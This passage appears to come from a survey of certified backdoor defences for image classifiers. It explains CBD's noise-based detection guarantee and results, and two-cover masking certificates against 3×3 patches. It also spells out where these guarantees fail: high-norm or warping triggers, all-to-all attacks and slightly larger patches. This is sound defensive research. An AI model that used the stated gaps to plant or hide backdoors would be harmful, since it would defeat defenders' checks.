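*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) certifies that a scan will detect a backdoor. The defender has a finished model and some clean images, and trains up to 100 clean models on those images for comparison. For each class, the scan takes one image that the model assigns to that class, makes 1,024 copies with random noise added, and records the share of copies that the model gives each label. It then averages these shares over the classes and takes the largest. In a clean model with K classes, this largest share can be close to 1/K. If the model has a backdoor and the trigger is faint, every clean image is close to its triggered version, so the model gives many of the noisy copies the target label and the largest share rises. The scan raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with those of the clean models.

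The scan is certain to raise the alarm if

Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest norm of the change the trigger makes to any chosen image, s is the alarm threshold and σ is the noise level. The quantity π measures how well the trigger survives noise. For the image on which the trigger does worst, it is the share of noisy copies of the triggered image that still receive the target label.

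With σ = 1.14, the value Xiang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and an assumed s of 0.5, a trigger with a norm of 0.75 is certain to be detectable if it survives the noise about 75% of the time. The white 3×3 square on black has a norm of 5.20, so for the same guarantee it would have to survive all but about three in a million noisy versions.

The test results fit this calculation. For random patterns with a norm of at most 0.75, Xiang and colleagues could certify detection of 98% of the backdoors on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 84% on house numbers and 40% on TinyImageNet. For the BadNets square, the certified share was at most 15% on traffic signs, 65% on house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10. They attribute these low figures to the trigger's large norm. In the same tests, the scan detected more of these backdoors than could be certified, with 90% detected on traffic signs, 95% on house numbers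 and 75% on CIFAR-10.

These figures are for the most sensitive setting, which ignores the highest fifth of the scores from the defender's own models. With many such models, the proof then guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most about 24%, and on CIFAR-10 the scan flagged 5 of 20 clean models. The guarantee also assumes that the defender's poorly trained models tend to score higher than a well-trained clean one, as they did in the tests.

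A defender cannot check the condition for a given suspect model, because Δ and π describe the unknown trigger. If the scan finds no backdoor, the defender can rule out only triggers that are faint and robust enough to meet the condition. The proof covers one trigger and one target label, so it does not extend to all-to-all attacks. Xiang and colleagues also could not detect a warping attack, because its trigger stopped working when noise was added. For the same reason, a defender can easily disable the warp by adding noise to the input images.

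### Certificates from covering the image

Masking certificates apply to patches up to a given width, whatever their norm, so they can handle the white square, which has too much contrast for RAB, but not the faint tint over the whole picture. As calculated earlier, wherever a 3×3 patch sits in a 32×32 image, one of 25 positions of an 8×8 cover hides it, but the defender does not know which one.

One solution is to use two covers at a time. The defender accepts a label if the model gives it under some cover and keeps giving it whichever second cover is added. Suppose the model labels the clean image correctly under every cover and every pair of covers, and the attacker then adds a 3×3 patch. The cover that hides the patch makes the image identical to the clean image under the same cover, so the model gives the correct label and keeps giving it under every second cover. A wrong label cannot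 pass the test, because one of the second covers hides the patch and restores the correct label. The defence therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch's texture and position.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker trained the model. It needs only the model's predictions on covered copies of the clean image, which number 25 with one cover and 300 with two. If the backdoor responded to the cover, for example because the trigger was also a black square, most clean images would fail this check and the defender would get no certificate for them. The certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that pass. A classifier that often needs the parts of the object hidden by the covers will have a low certified accuracy even if it has no backdoor.

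The proof fails if the patch is one pixel wider. A 4×4 patch fits into the image in 841 places, and in 216 of them, about 26%, none of the 25 covers hides it completely. The best cover leaves at most one row and one column of the patch visible, so the defence may still work, but the defender can't prove it. Moving the covers closer together restores the proof for 4×4 patches, but requires 36 covers and 666 predictions for each image. No arrangement of single 8×8 covers can hide a 9×9 patch, or two 3×3 patches in opposite corners of the image.
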